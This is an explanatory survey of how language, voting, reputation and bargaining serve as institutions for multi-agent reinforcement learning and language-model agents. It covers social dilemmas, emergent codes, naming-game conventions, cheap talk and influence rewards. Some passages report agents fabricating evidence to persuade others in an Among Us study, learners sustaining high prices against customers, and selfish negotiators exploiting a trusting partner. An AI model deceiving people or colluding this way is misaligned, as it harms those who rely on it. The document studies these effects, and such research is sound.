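# Language, voting, reputation and bargaining as institutions for learning agents

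## Institutions and learning agents

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called a learning agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. When several learning agents share an environment, each with its own reward, they often settle into behaviour that leaves them all worse off than they could be. People face the same problem when they overfish seas or leave dues unpaid, and they have eased it by talking, voting, keeping track of who can be trusted, and bargaining. Researchers have built versions of all four for artificial agents. Early experiments used small programs that learned from scratch. Many recent ones use language-model agents, in which a pretrained language model makes the choices, usually after reading a description of the game and without being trained on it.

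### What counts as an institution

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) took the word "institution" from economics and political science. They define an institution as a system of beliefs, norms or rules that sets the "rules of the game" for a group. It shapes what members can do and what follows from their actions, which produces stable patterns of behaviour. The definition covers both a parliament and the habit of driving on the left. Dafoe and colleagues call a pattern a convention when interests coincide and people only need to match one another, and a norm when interests partly conflict and the group backs the pattern with rewards and sanctions. Most people reserve "institution" for more elaborate and formal arrangements that assign roles, powers and resources. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Infrastructure*, an introductory course unit,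 uses "infrastructure" for much the same thing.

Institutions can be emergent or designed, informal or formal, decentralised or centralised. Emergent institutions are usually informal and decentralised too, but not always, and an institution's properties can change over time. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of file sharing. At first, users refuse to send files to people who share nothing. Later, a programmer writes the same rule into the network, which then slows the service for anyone who does not contribute.

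A centralised institution has a trusted authority that makes and enforces decisions for the group. This requires a body with enough control over the agents' environment to set the rules, but the Cooperative AI Foundation points out that such a body may not exist or may not want to promote cooperation. A decentralised institution has no such authority, so the agents have to regulate one another's behaviour.

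Dafoe and colleagues list four capabilities that cooperation needs (understanding, communication, commitment and institutions), and language falls under communication rather than institutions. They class the platform or protocol within which agents bargain as a decentralised institution, and voting as a centralised one. Reputation can be either. Agents can rate each other without help, but a central authority can often improve the system, for instance by issuing identities that agents use to avoid partners with a bad record.

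The categories in their scheme overlap. Reputation also appears as a commitment device, because an agent that breaks a commitment can lose its good reputation. A code that a group of agents has settled on is a convention in exactly their sense, which seems reason enough to study language alongside voting, reputation and bargaining.

Computer scientists were designing institutions for programs long before most of those programs learned. In Reid Smith's contract net protocol of 1980, a program announces a task, collects bids from other programs and awards the task to the most suitable bidder. In the 1990s, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed "social laws", which are restrictions that a designer fixes in advance. If robots must keep to the right, for example, they need not negotiate every time they meet. Electronic institutions, whose early model was the auction house, put software between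 the agents that lets through only the messages the rules allow at that moment. Much of this work could assume that agents would obey, because the designer wrote the agents or controlled the channel between them, but a learning agent that is free to break a rule will follow it only as long as doing so brings more reward than breaking it.

### Several learners in one environment

In the single-agent setting, the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the agent receives a reward as the state changes. The agent's way of picking actions is its policy, and the aim is to find a policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The agent is short-sighted when γ is near 0 and becomes more patient as γ approaches 1.

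A Markov game extends a Markov decision process to several agents. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a game in which the next state and each agent's reward depend on the current state and the actions of all the agents together. Earlier events matter only if the state contains a record of them. In many versions, each agent sees only part of the state. Agents that all receive the same reward are a team, while agents whose rewards always sum to zero are pure rivals. Games between these two extremes are called mixed-motive games, and institutions are most useful in them.

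The easiest way to train agents in such a game is to let each one learn independently, as if the others were part of the scenery. Q-learning is the standard example. The agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), each of them a guess at the long-run reward from taking action a in state s. After every step it shifts the relevant entry a fraction α, the learning rate, towards what it has just experienced:

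$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,]$$

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the new state. For a single agent in an unchanging environment with finitely many states and actions, the estimates provably converge to the correct values under certain conditions on α. This guarantee is lost when several agents learn at once, because whenever one improves its policy, the others' environment changes, and so do the values they are trying to estimate. An independent learner also ignores the fact that changing its own policy will cause the others to change theirs.

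### Why independent learners drift to defection

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows the harm this blindness causes. Two agents simultaneously decide whether to give up c = 1 in reward so that the other gains b = 5. Giving up the 1 is called cooperation, and keeping it is called defection. The table gives the agent's own reward first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 4, 4 | −1, 5 |
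| Agent defects | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a social dilemma because each agent gains by defecting, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Social welfare, the sum of the rewards, is 8 when both cooperate and 0 when both defect. Du and colleagues distinguish two motives for defecting, greed and fear, and the Prisoner's Dilemma has both. Greed is the motive to get 5 instead of 4 when the partner cooperates, and fear is the motive to get 0 instead of −1 when the partner defects. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. In a single round, the only equilibrium is mutual defection.

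Agents can learn their way to mutual defection without knowing any game theory. Let the agent cooperate with probability q and its partner with probability p. The agent's expected reward is then 5p − q, so lowering q raises the reward whatever p is. Suppose both start at 0.9, where each earns 3.6 a round. The agent tries 0.8 and, with its partner unchanged, earns 3.7, so it keeps the change. The partner does the same, and now each earns 3.2. Each further reduction would also raise an agent's reward if its partner's behaviour stayed fixed, so both continue until they reach 0. Each agent's losses come from its partner's reductions, which an independent learner observes only as a change for the worse in its environment.

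That argument holds for agents that treat every round as a fresh start, but the outcome is less certain when agents are patient and remember past rounds. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) maps the behaviour of two Q-learners against their learning rate and discount factor and finds three regions: high cooperation, low cooperation and full defection. Defection prevails when the players are short-sighted or ignore their experience. Q-learners also need not settle at an equilibrium. In *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025), some pairs stay near mutual cooperation for a long time, and others start to oscillate only after millions of steps. The initial Q-value estimates affect which of these happens.

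*Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence for cooperation without any added device. Its agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and remember only the last round. They never stop exploring, so they keep changing strategies, and cooperation has to be judged by how much of the time they cooperate. Always defecting is an equilibrium for all payoffs. For some payoffs, there is also a cooperative equilibrium called win-stay, lose-shift, in which an agent cooperates if both agents did the same thing last round and defects otherwise. Meylahn and Schäfer reasoned that a strategy is fragile if, in some situation, its chosen action is only slightly better than the alternative, because random fluctuations can then reverse the ranking of the two actions.

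With b = 5, c = 1 and almost no exploration, an agent in a pair of constant defectors loses 1 by cooperating once. If both agents play win-stay, lose-shift, a single defection gains 1 now but loses 4 in the next round, when both defect, for a net loss of 4γ − 1. The two losses are equal at γ = 0.5, and cooperation is the more stable pattern for more patient agents. Exploration raises this threshold. Under their formula, it is about 0.63 if the agents act at random in a tenth of the rounds, and about 0.83 if they do so in a fifth.

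The formula is a heuristic, but it did well in simulation. Meylahn and Schäfer ran 13,680 combinations of settings from ten starting points each, for 200 million rounds a run, and scored how well the threshold separated mostly cooperative settings from mostly defecting ones. The threshold scored between 0.85 and 0.95, on a scale where 1 is perfect and a rule that always gives the same answer gets at most 0.5. The tendency to drift to defection therefore has a known exception, but it is a narrow one that applies to two agents with two actions, who always play the same partner and have a very long time to learn.

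Cooperation can also harm people outside the game. Meylahn and Schäfer study these learners as a model of pricing algorithms, where "cooperation" means that two sellers keep prices high at their customers' expense. Social welfare in a game counts only the players, so it leaves out the harm to customers.

### When the dilemma becomes a coordination problem

Repetition changes the kind of problem the agents face. Suppose a coin toss after each round decides whether the game continues, so it lasts two rounds on average. An agent can always defect, or it can be a conditional cooperator, which cooperates until its partner defects and then defects from then on. Adding up the expected rewards over the whole game gives a new table.

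| | Partner cooperates conditionally | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates conditionally | 8, 8 | −1, 5 |
| Agent always defects | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

Greed is no longer a reason to defect, since 8 is more than 5. Fear still is, because a conditional cooperator that meets a defector loses 1. Game theorists call this pattern a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag together but go hungry if they try it alone. It has two equilibria in which both agents play the same strategy, one good and one bad, and an agent's best choice depends on what it expects its partner to do. Here conditional cooperation is the better choice if the chance of meeting another conditional cooperator is above one in four. Two agents stuck in mutual defection would both gain if they switched together, but an agent that switches first loses by doing so.

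So the agents now need a reason to expect the same thing, rather than a change in their incentives. Often there are more than two stable patterns, and the agents rank them differently. If one agent cooperates in every round and the other only in every second round, they average 1.5 and 4.5. Both prefer that to 0, and patient agents can sustain it by threatening to return to defection. The agent averaging 1.5 would rather they both got 4. Du and colleagues observe that mixed-motive games contain many poor equilibria. To leave one, the agents may have to agree on who gets how much as well as which equilibrium to move to.

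### The recurring test games

Four games recur in the experiments. The donation game is a one-sided Prisoner's Dilemma in which a donor decides whether to give up c so that a recipient gains b. The recipient makes no choice in that encounter, so the game suits studies where partners keep changing and any return has to come from somebody else.

The Coin Game, which Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich introduced in 2017, adds space and movement. Two agents of different colours move around a grid and collect coins in those colours. Taking a coin of one's own colour harms nobody, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour penalises that agent.

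Cleanup and Harvest are larger games. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, describe five-agent versions of both, in which each agent earns 1 for every apple it collects. In Cleanup, apples grow only if a distant body of water stays clean. Waste builds up in the water, and each episode starts with slightly too much for any apples to grow. Some agent has to leave the orchard to clean, but each earns more if another does it. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more uncollected apples nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. Agents in both games can also fire a beam that fines any agent it hits. Hughes and colleagues found that standard self-interested learners failed to reach good outcomes in either game.

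In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how much agents lose when each pursues its own reward. They trained agents with the same standard algorithm, first with individual rewards and then with a single reward common to all. With the common reward, the average return rose from 39 to 164 in the Coin Game, from 67 to 420 in an open version of Harvest, and from 0 to 970 in Cleanup. The return in Cleanup was even higher, at 1,780, when each agent valued another's reward half as much as its own, probably because a fully shared reward makes it hard for an agent to tell which of its actions helped.

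Agents also have different reasons to defect in different games. Guo and colleagues mixed cooperative and selfish agents in varying numbers and found that the reason was mainly fear in the Coin Game and open Harvest, where an agent did better by cooperating if all the others cooperated but by defecting if some did not. In Cleanup the reason was greed, since an agent gained by staying among the apples once enough others were cleaning. The test compared only two trained policies per game, so the results might differ with a cleverer defector. If the finding holds, assuring agents that the others will cooperate could help a lot in Harvest but would help much less in Cleanup.

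### What each device changes

Each of the four institutions changes a different part of the game with payoffs of 5 and 1. Language changes the agents' information by letting them exchange messages, but it leaves the rewards unchanged, so an agent that has promised to cooperate still gains 1 by defecting. Voting replaces separate choices with a joint one. If the ballot offers "both cooperate" or "both defect", and some mechanism carries out the result, neither agent can defect alone and each chooses between 4 and 0. Reputation adds a memory of conduct that later partners can consult, so an agent that gains 1 by defecting today may lose a benefit of 5 from a stranger tomorrow. Help that returns through third parties is called indirect reciprocity. Bargaining lets the agents propose and accept terms before they act, choosing among divisions such as 4 and 4 or 1.5 and 4.5. Unless a contract or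 something else enforces the terms, each agent must still find it worthwhile to keep them.

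## How agents with a shared goal learn a common code

A language is an institution in the same way that driving on the left is. Any sound could stand for any meaning, but once a group settles on a code, each member does best by using it as the others do. If a navigator starts saying "left" for right, the driver takes the wrong turn and both arrive late. As long as the two want the same thing, nobody has to enforce the code.

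A shared code can be counted as an institution, because what an agent can achieve with a message depends on what the others take it to mean, and that shared expectation shapes behaviour. The case against counting language as an institution applies only to the channel that carries the messages. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) define a message as an action that other agents can observe but that has no direct effect on the environment or the reward. A channel for such messages sets no rules and rewards no one, which is a good reason to classify it under communication, as Dafoe and colleagues do. The code is fragile because only a common interest keeps agents to it, and they no longer have that common interest when a sender can gain by misleading.

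### Lewis's signalling game

In his book *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis modelled how a code can hold without enforcement. In the simplest version of his signalling game, a sender sees which of two equally likely states holds and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees the signal but not the state, and picks one of two acts. A different act is right in each state. Both agents earn 1 if the receiver picks the right act and 0 otherwise.

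The sender has four ways of matching signals to states, and the receiver has four ways of matching acts to signals, which makes 16 combinations. Two of them, the two equally good codes, always succeed. Two always fail because the agents use opposite codes. In the other twelve, the sender sends the same signal in both states or the receiver does the same thing whatever it sees, so the agents succeed half the time, which is no better than guessing.

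Learners can move from guessing to a code through a chance bias in the signals. Suppose the sender sends signal A 60% of the time in state 1 and 40% of the time in state 2. A receiver that answers A with act 1 is then right 60% of the time. Once the receiver does this, the sender earns more by always sending A in state 1, and the bias grows into a full code. The opposite bias would have led to the opposite code. Guessing is also an equilibrium, because a sender gains nothing by sending informative signals to a receiver that ignores the signals.

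With three states, three signals and three acts there are six perfect codes, but agents can also get stuck on a partial one:

| State | Signal | Act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | right |
| 2 | A | 1 | wrong |
| 3 | B or C | 3 | right |

This code succeeds two thirds of the time, and neither agent can improve it alone. In state 2, the sender has no signal that would produce act 2. If the receiver started answering B with act 2 while the sender still used B for state 3, successes would become failures. Both agents have to change at once, so a group can stay with a mediocre language even though no one benefits from its flaws.

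### RIAL and DIAL

Lewis's game allows only a few codes, but agents that act over many steps and remember what they saw have far more available. Foerster and colleagues asked whether neural networks could find a good code. All agents in their tasks receive the same reward, but each sees only part of the situation.

Their simpler method is reinforced inter-agent learning, or RIAL. At each step, an agent's network takes in the agent's observation, the message the other agent sent at the previous step, the agent's own last action and message, and a memory of earlier steps. The network outputs a Q-value for each possible action and each possible message. The agent picks the highest-valued action and, separately, the highest-valued message, but chooses at random 5% of the time while exploring. It learns which messages to send the same way it learns which actions to take, from the reward that follows.

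The sender has very little to learn from at first, because a useful message brings no reward until the receiver understands it. Foerster and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a small game in which each of two agents sees a random bit, and the reward is +1 or −1 depending on both bits and the receiver's act. Before the agents have a code, every message and every act has an average reward of 0, so the sender has no reason to prefer one message to another.

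Differentiable inter-agent learning, or DIAL, gets round this by letting the sender learn from the receiver's mistakes. During training, the sender puts out a real number m instead of choosing a symbol. The channel adds random noise to m and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function. After training, the channel carries only a single bit:

$$\hat m = \begin{cases} \text{logistic}(m + \text{noise}) & \text{during training} \\ 1 \text{ if } m > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0 & \text{in use} \end{cases}$$

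The receiver's network uses this number to predict its reward, and training works backwards through the network to find how each part contributed to the prediction error. In RIAL this stops at the receiver's input, but in DIAL it continues through the channel into the sender's network, which adjusts m in the direction that would have reduced the receiver's error. These corrections depend on what the receiver saw and did, so they do not average to zero in the two-bit game. The noise also pushes the sender towards extreme values of m, so the message is preserved when m is later rounded to 0 or 1.

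The main test was a riddle about prisoners in separate cells. Each day the warden takes one prisoner, chosen at random, to a room with a light switch. The prisoner sees the switch, can flip it, and can announce that everyone has visited the room. The switch is therefore a one-bit message to whoever comes next. The group receives a reward of 1 for a correct announcement, -1 for a false one, and 0 if nobody makes an announcement before time runs out.

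With three prisoners, RIAL and DIAL both learned the best possible strategy within 5,000 episodes and easily beat agents that could not communicate. In DIAL's solution, the switch showed whether one or two different prisoners had visited so far. With four prisoners, DIAL did best when all agents used copies of one network, while RIAL agents with separate networks did no better than agents without a switch. DIAL's lead over RIAL was wider in a game where two agents had to tell each other which handwritten digit they saw, one bit at a time. DIAL's agents invented a binary code for the digits, while RIAL failed to learn.

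DIAL's advantage depends on a single trainer having access to the inside of every agent's network. That is reasonable for a team of robots with one owner. Agents with separate owners would have to learn more like RIAL's agents, by trial and error.

### Testing whether messages matter

*Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks* (2016), an earlier paper by the same group, compared learners that had a working switch with learners whose switch was disabled. Their results clearly diverged only after about 3,500 episodes, when the agents with a working switch began using it to communicate. Many later researchers instead looked at which messages agents sent in which situations, but this method can mislead.

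Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, separated two things that communication requires. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. An agent shows positive listening if a message changes its behaviour. Their agents played games with random payoffs that changed every round, and could send each other a free symbol before acting. Interests overlapped only partly, unlike in the riddle. Lowe and colleagues measured signalling by how much an agent's message m reveals about its own next action a:

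$$SC = \sum_{a,m} p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

An agent's messages can reveal its moves even when other agents learn nothing from them. Lowe and colleagues measured how much the messages revealed with a score called speaker consistency, which is 0 if they reveal nothing. In games with two actions, the score was 0.202. It was still 0.198 when a random symbol replaced every message before it arrived, which left the agents nothing to learn from the messages. The score dropped to 0.028 when each agent had separate networks for acting and talking, so the link between messages and moves was a by-product of using the same network for both.

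Lowe and colleagues tested for listening by changing a message while keeping everything else fixed and checking whether the receiver's choice changed. The choice hardly changed in 89% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games. They warn against testing communication by cutting the channel after training, because a network may fail on unfamiliar input even if the messages had carried nothing useful. Training a second group without a channel is a better comparison, and the riddle results pass that test.

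### Why outsiders could not read the codes

Even a code that agents use successfully can be opaque to everyone else. People can understand new phrases because language is compositional, meaning that words like "red" and "square" keep their meanings in "red square". Suppose agents have to name nine objects, one for each combination of three colours and three shapes, using two-symbol messages from a three-symbol alphabet. They could use any of 362,880 codes that give each object its own message. Only 72 of these, or one in 5,040, use one position for colour and the other for shape. All the codes earn the same reward as long as the agents name only these nine objects, so learners have no incentive to find one that a person would consider sensible. Satwik Kottur and colleagues summarised the problem in the title of a 2017 paper, *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*.

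Agents may not all share one code. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) describes agents that use a word in one sense when sending and another when receiving, so particular pairs have separate codes instead of a common language.

Researchers still train agents to invent codes, mostly where a full human language would be too slow or unnecessary, but finding a code is still difficult. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) studied robots that handle an object together when only one can see the target. A hand-built sender could perform better with two bits than a learned sender did. Since both had the same bandwidth, the learned sender's problem was finding a code. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) argues for hand-designed protocols wherever people need to diagnose failures, because learned ones are harder to interpret.

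### Agents that start with a language

Pretrained language models start with a human language, so they don't have to develop a common code from scratch. They still have to learn which information is worth sending and how to use the messages they receive.

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to play a version of the video game *Among Us*. Four crewmates share a goal, but a fifth player is an imposter who tries to kill them. When someone finds a body, the players talk and then vote to eject a suspect. The result of a game gives little information about which remarks helped, so Sarkar and colleagues added two training signals. The first teaches listening by having the crewmates name their suspect after each message and training them to pick the true imposter. The second rewards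 the speaker by the total rise in the probability that the crewmates assign to the true imposter. For example, if a remark raises that probability from 0.25 to 0.5 for each of three crewmates, the speaker's reward is 0.75.

Crewmates trained to listen and rewarded for speaking won twice as often as crewmates trained only on the game's own rewards. Most of the improvement came from learning to listen. The crewmates still won 51% to 56% of games against imposters trained to mislead them.

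Training also tended to pull the agents away from English. Without a strong enough penalty for departing from the original model, they began to produce random text. When all crewmates learned together, they sometimes adopted a convention of staying silent and voting against whoever spoke, since only the imposter did. This won nearly every game at first, but it would fail if the imposter knew the convention or a crewmate did not. Sarkar and colleagues prevented it by keeping one crewmate fixed while the rest learned. Crewmates could still invent evidence, and the training encouraged this by rewarding them for persuading others of the right answer by any means.

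Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, tied the reward to true statements. Their agents have to choose the best of several options from a table of ratings, and each sees only part of the table. The trainer calculates the probability p that an agent should give the correct option, based on what the agent has seen and heard. The agent's surprisal is −log₂ p, and a message earns the amount by which it lowers the team's total surprisal. If a rating raises p from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners, it earns two bits. Repeating what everyone knows earns nothing. A lucky guess also earns nothing, because the speaker must have evidence for the claim. The trainer penalizes invented ratings. A question earns credit based on how much a truthful answer would lower the total.

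Chen and colleagues trained three small models this way and tested them on seven other tasks. Each model improved on all seven, and its total score was higher than with any competing method, including training on the team's final result alone. The rewards can be calculated only where every fact can be checked, but the improvement on other tasks suggests that the habits carry over.

### New conventions among language-model agents

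Agents that share a language still have other things to agree on. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) uses a naming game to test whether agents can form a new convention without a leader. In each round, two agents picked at random from a group of 24 each choose one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they do not. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. The instructions do not mention a group, and agents earn nothing for group-wide agreement.

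Every group settled on a single letter. Groups built on three of the four models agreed by round 15, while those built on Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing among 26 letters.

Agents settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. With only Q and M to choose from, agents running on Llama 3.1 first picked M 50.8% of the time. But after one failed attempt with each letter, agents that had tried M first went back to M in 85% of cases, while those that had tried Q first went back to Q in only 45%. Testing agents one at a time before they interact would not reveal this bias.

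Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised a well-known game from their training data, and that it is trivial for an agent to repeat a choice that has just worked. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that if agents always repeated their first success, different pairs would get stuck on different letters. They also reported that the models, when questioned, took the game to have only two players. This makes it unlikely that the models were replaying a known result for whole populations, although, as Flint Ashery and colleagues acknowledge, the habit of repeating what works may still come from the training data.

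The word a group settles on becomes more predictable as the group grows. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how four models choose between two words for every possible memory, then used these records to simulate large populations. Above a certain size, a population that reached agreement always chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A group could also settle on a different word from the one its agents preferred individually. But large groups do not always reach agreement. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) cites work by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia in which agents agreed on an arbitrary choice only below a critical group size.

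Agents that refuse to adapt can overturn a convention that nobody enforces. Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the rival letter, and found that the share needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, repeated the test in simulated populations of 10,000 where agents met only their neighbours in a network. In the most uneven network, the typical share needed was 16% when the stubborn agents were placed at random, but 3% when they held the best-connected positions. For most models, the networked populations were easier to convert than populations in which anyone could meet anyone, so experiments with random pairing can overstate how stable a convention is.

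## Talk between agents whose interests conflict

An agent in a naming game has no reason to mislead its partner, because both lose points when their letters differ. When interests conflict, a sender can gain from a false message, so the receiver has to consider why the sender chose it. Economists call messages cheap talk if sending them does not itself lower the sender's payoff, they do not commit the sender to any action, and nothing ties them to what the sender does, so it can lie. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) takes these three properties from Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin.

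### How much a biased sender can convey

In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a receiver can learn from a sender with different aims. The sender knows a fact that the receiver does not, and the receiver takes an action that affects both. In their standard example, the fact is a number θ, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For instance, θ could be the share of a budget that a project needs. The receiver wants to grant θ, while the sender wants θ + b, so b measures the conflict between them. Each agent's loss is the square of the difference between the grant and the amount it wanted.

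The receiver can't rely on exact reports. Suppose b is 0.1 and the receiver believes whatever it hears. A sender that needs 0.5 will then claim 0.6. If the receiver starts subtracting 0.1 from every claim, the sender will add 0.2, and soon the receiver can learn nothing from the claims.

Truthful reporting can last if the reports are vague. For example, the sender might say "low" if it needs less than 0.3 and "high" otherwise. The receiver grants the average need in each case, which is 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A sender that needs 0.2 wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it prefers to say "low". A sender that needs 0.35 wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so it prefers to say "high". Neither gains by lying, because it would receive an amount further from what it wants.

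The number of different messages n that can carry information in this way depends on b:

$$2n(n-1)\,b < 1$$

There can be at most seven messages when b = 0.01, three when b = 0.05, and two when b = 0.1. When b is 0.25 or more, there is only one, so the sender conveys nothing. As in Lewis's game, guessing is also an equilibrium, and learners can get stuck there even when their interests are close.

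### A promise in two games

A message can also be about what the sender intends to do. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gains 1 by defecting whether or not its partner believes its promise to cooperate. An agent that plans to defect will therefore promise just as readily as one that plans to cooperate, so the partner learns nothing from the promise. Even if the partner believed the promise, it would do better to defect.

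In the repeated version, the Stag Hunt, conditional cooperation is the better choice when the chance of meeting another conditional cooperator is above 0.25. A promise that raises the listener's estimate of that chance from 0.1 to 0.3 therefore makes conditional cooperation the listener's best choice. A sender that expects to be believed earns 8 by keeping the promise and 5 by breaking it. Talk can thus move both agents from the bad equilibrium to the good one without changing any reward.

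The game theorist Robert Aumann raised a difficulty with this in 1990. An agent that plans to defect would make the same promise, because it gets 5 instead of 0 if its partner cooperates. The promise is worth keeping once the partner believes it, but that does not prove the sender means it. The difficulty disappears in games where a defector earns the same whatever its partner does, because a defector then has no motive to lie.

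### Negotiators with private values

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) tested whether learning agents would learn to use cheap talk when dividing goods. Two agents share a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent has a private value between 0 and 10 for each kind of item. They take turns proposing which items they would keep, and either agent can end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they run out of turns, both get nothing. Cao and colleagues drew the number of turns at random, between four and ten, because if the agents knew which turn was last, one could wait until then and make a lopsided offer that the other would have to accept.

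The agents had up to two channels. The proposal channel showed each agent the other's latest proposed division, which was binding if accepted. The free channel carried strings of up to six symbols from an alphabet of eleven, with no meaning fixed in advance. When the proposal channel was closed, agents still made proposals but could not see each other's, so they could use only the symbols to decide whether to accept. Selfish agents were rewarded for the value of the items they each obtained, and prosocial agents for the total value that both obtained.

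Selfish agents learned to bargain through proposals. They ended up with roughly equal shares, each worth more than half of what the agent could have got by taking everything. Both settled for less than they first proposed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first agent's final reward was 0.24 below the value of its opening proposal, and the second agent's was 0.18 below. The agents did not learn to bargain through the free channel. With only that channel open, they alternated at random in taking all the items, and most of their messages repeated a single symbol. They obtained 75% of the highest possible joint value, compared with 77% with no channel and 87% with both channels.

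Prosocial agents did best with free messages alone, reaching 99% of the highest joint value. They reached 93% with proposals alone and 95% with neither. They could do this well without communicating because giving one agent everything it values even slightly is already a good division. Messages added only four percentage points, but they also made the results much more consistent.

To find out what the symbols meant, Cao and colleagues trained a separate network to predict each agent's private values from the messages. For prosocial pairs, it predicted the second agent's values correctly 81% of the time and the first agent's 26% of the time, when chance was about 20%. The second agent had become the speaker and reported its values, while the first listened and worked out the best division. For selfish pairs, the predictions were right 21% and 25% of the time.

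The experiment cannot support Cao and colleagues' interpretation that language needs cooperation to emerge. The agents had no memory of earlier games, so a liar faced no consequences, and Cao and colleagues suspected that repeated play would make cheap talk more credible. The interpretation also fits poorly with a result in their appendix, where selfish agents with the free channel obtained 74% of the joint value when games always allowed ten turns, compared with 23% for selfish agents with no channel. The channel therefore had some effect, though the symbols may have conveyed nothing about values and only affected when agents accepted.

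Knowing who their partners are can be very valuable to selfish agents even when talk is useless to them. In a further experiment, a selfish agent negotiated through proposals with a community of ten agents, only one of them prosocial. It scored 0.81 against the prosocial agent when partners were anonymous and 0.96 when they carried name tags, which let it learn whom to exploit.

In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Michael Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021) used a sender and a receiver, as Crawford and Sobel had, and varied the distance between the two agents' targets to test learners at many points between full agreement and full conflict. Selfish agents learned to communicate when their interests overlapped more than they clashed, and they communicated more as the overlap grew. Communication also improved when agents used a learning method that accounts for how the partner will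 learn from their behaviour, especially where competition was stronger. These results are close to what the theory predicts, and they suggest that the failure in the negotiation game was due to that game and its learners rather than to selfishness in general. Researchers have paid much less attention to complete conflict. The survey *Emergent Language* found only one study in which agents competed with no common goal.

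### Rewarding agents for influence

If selfish agents do not discover a use for a channel, a designer can reward them for using it. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents an extra reward for changing what other agents do. When agent k sends a message m, the calculation starts with the probability that a listener j will take each action a after hearing it, written p_j(a | m). It then replaces m with the other messages that k could have sent and works out what j would have done after each. Averaging these, weighted by how likely k was to send each message, gives the listener's behaviour without knowledge of the message, p̄_j(a). The influence reward c is the gap between the two, added up over all listeners:

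$$c_k = \sum_{j \neq k} \sum_a p_j(a \mid m)\,\log_2 \frac{p_j(a \mid m)}{\bar p_j(a)}$$

Suppose an agent is equally likely to send A or B, and its only listener goes to the orchard 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B. Someone who didn't know the message would expect the listener to go half the time. The sender's reward for either message is then about 0.53 bits. If the listener behaves the same way after both messages, that reward is zero. The agent's total reward is αe + βc, where e is the reward from the game, c is the reward for the message, and the designer chooses the weights α and β.

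Jaques and colleagues tried this in Cleanup and Harvest with five agents. In one version the agents influenced one another through their movements, and in another through a message channel. Both versions needed access to the other agents' networks to calculate the reward. In a third, each agent learned its own model of what the others would do and used it to calculate its influence, so the agents could train independently. The table gives the final collective reward and includes the earlier inequity aversion method of Hughes and colleagues, which penalises agents when their rewards differ too much from those of the group.

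| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through movements | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence through movements, using own model of others | 392 | 588 |

Agents in all three influence versions scored higher than agents with only the game reward. The scores come from the best settings found in a search. Jaques and colleagues also left out Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because an idle agent makes it easier for the others to harvest sustainably.

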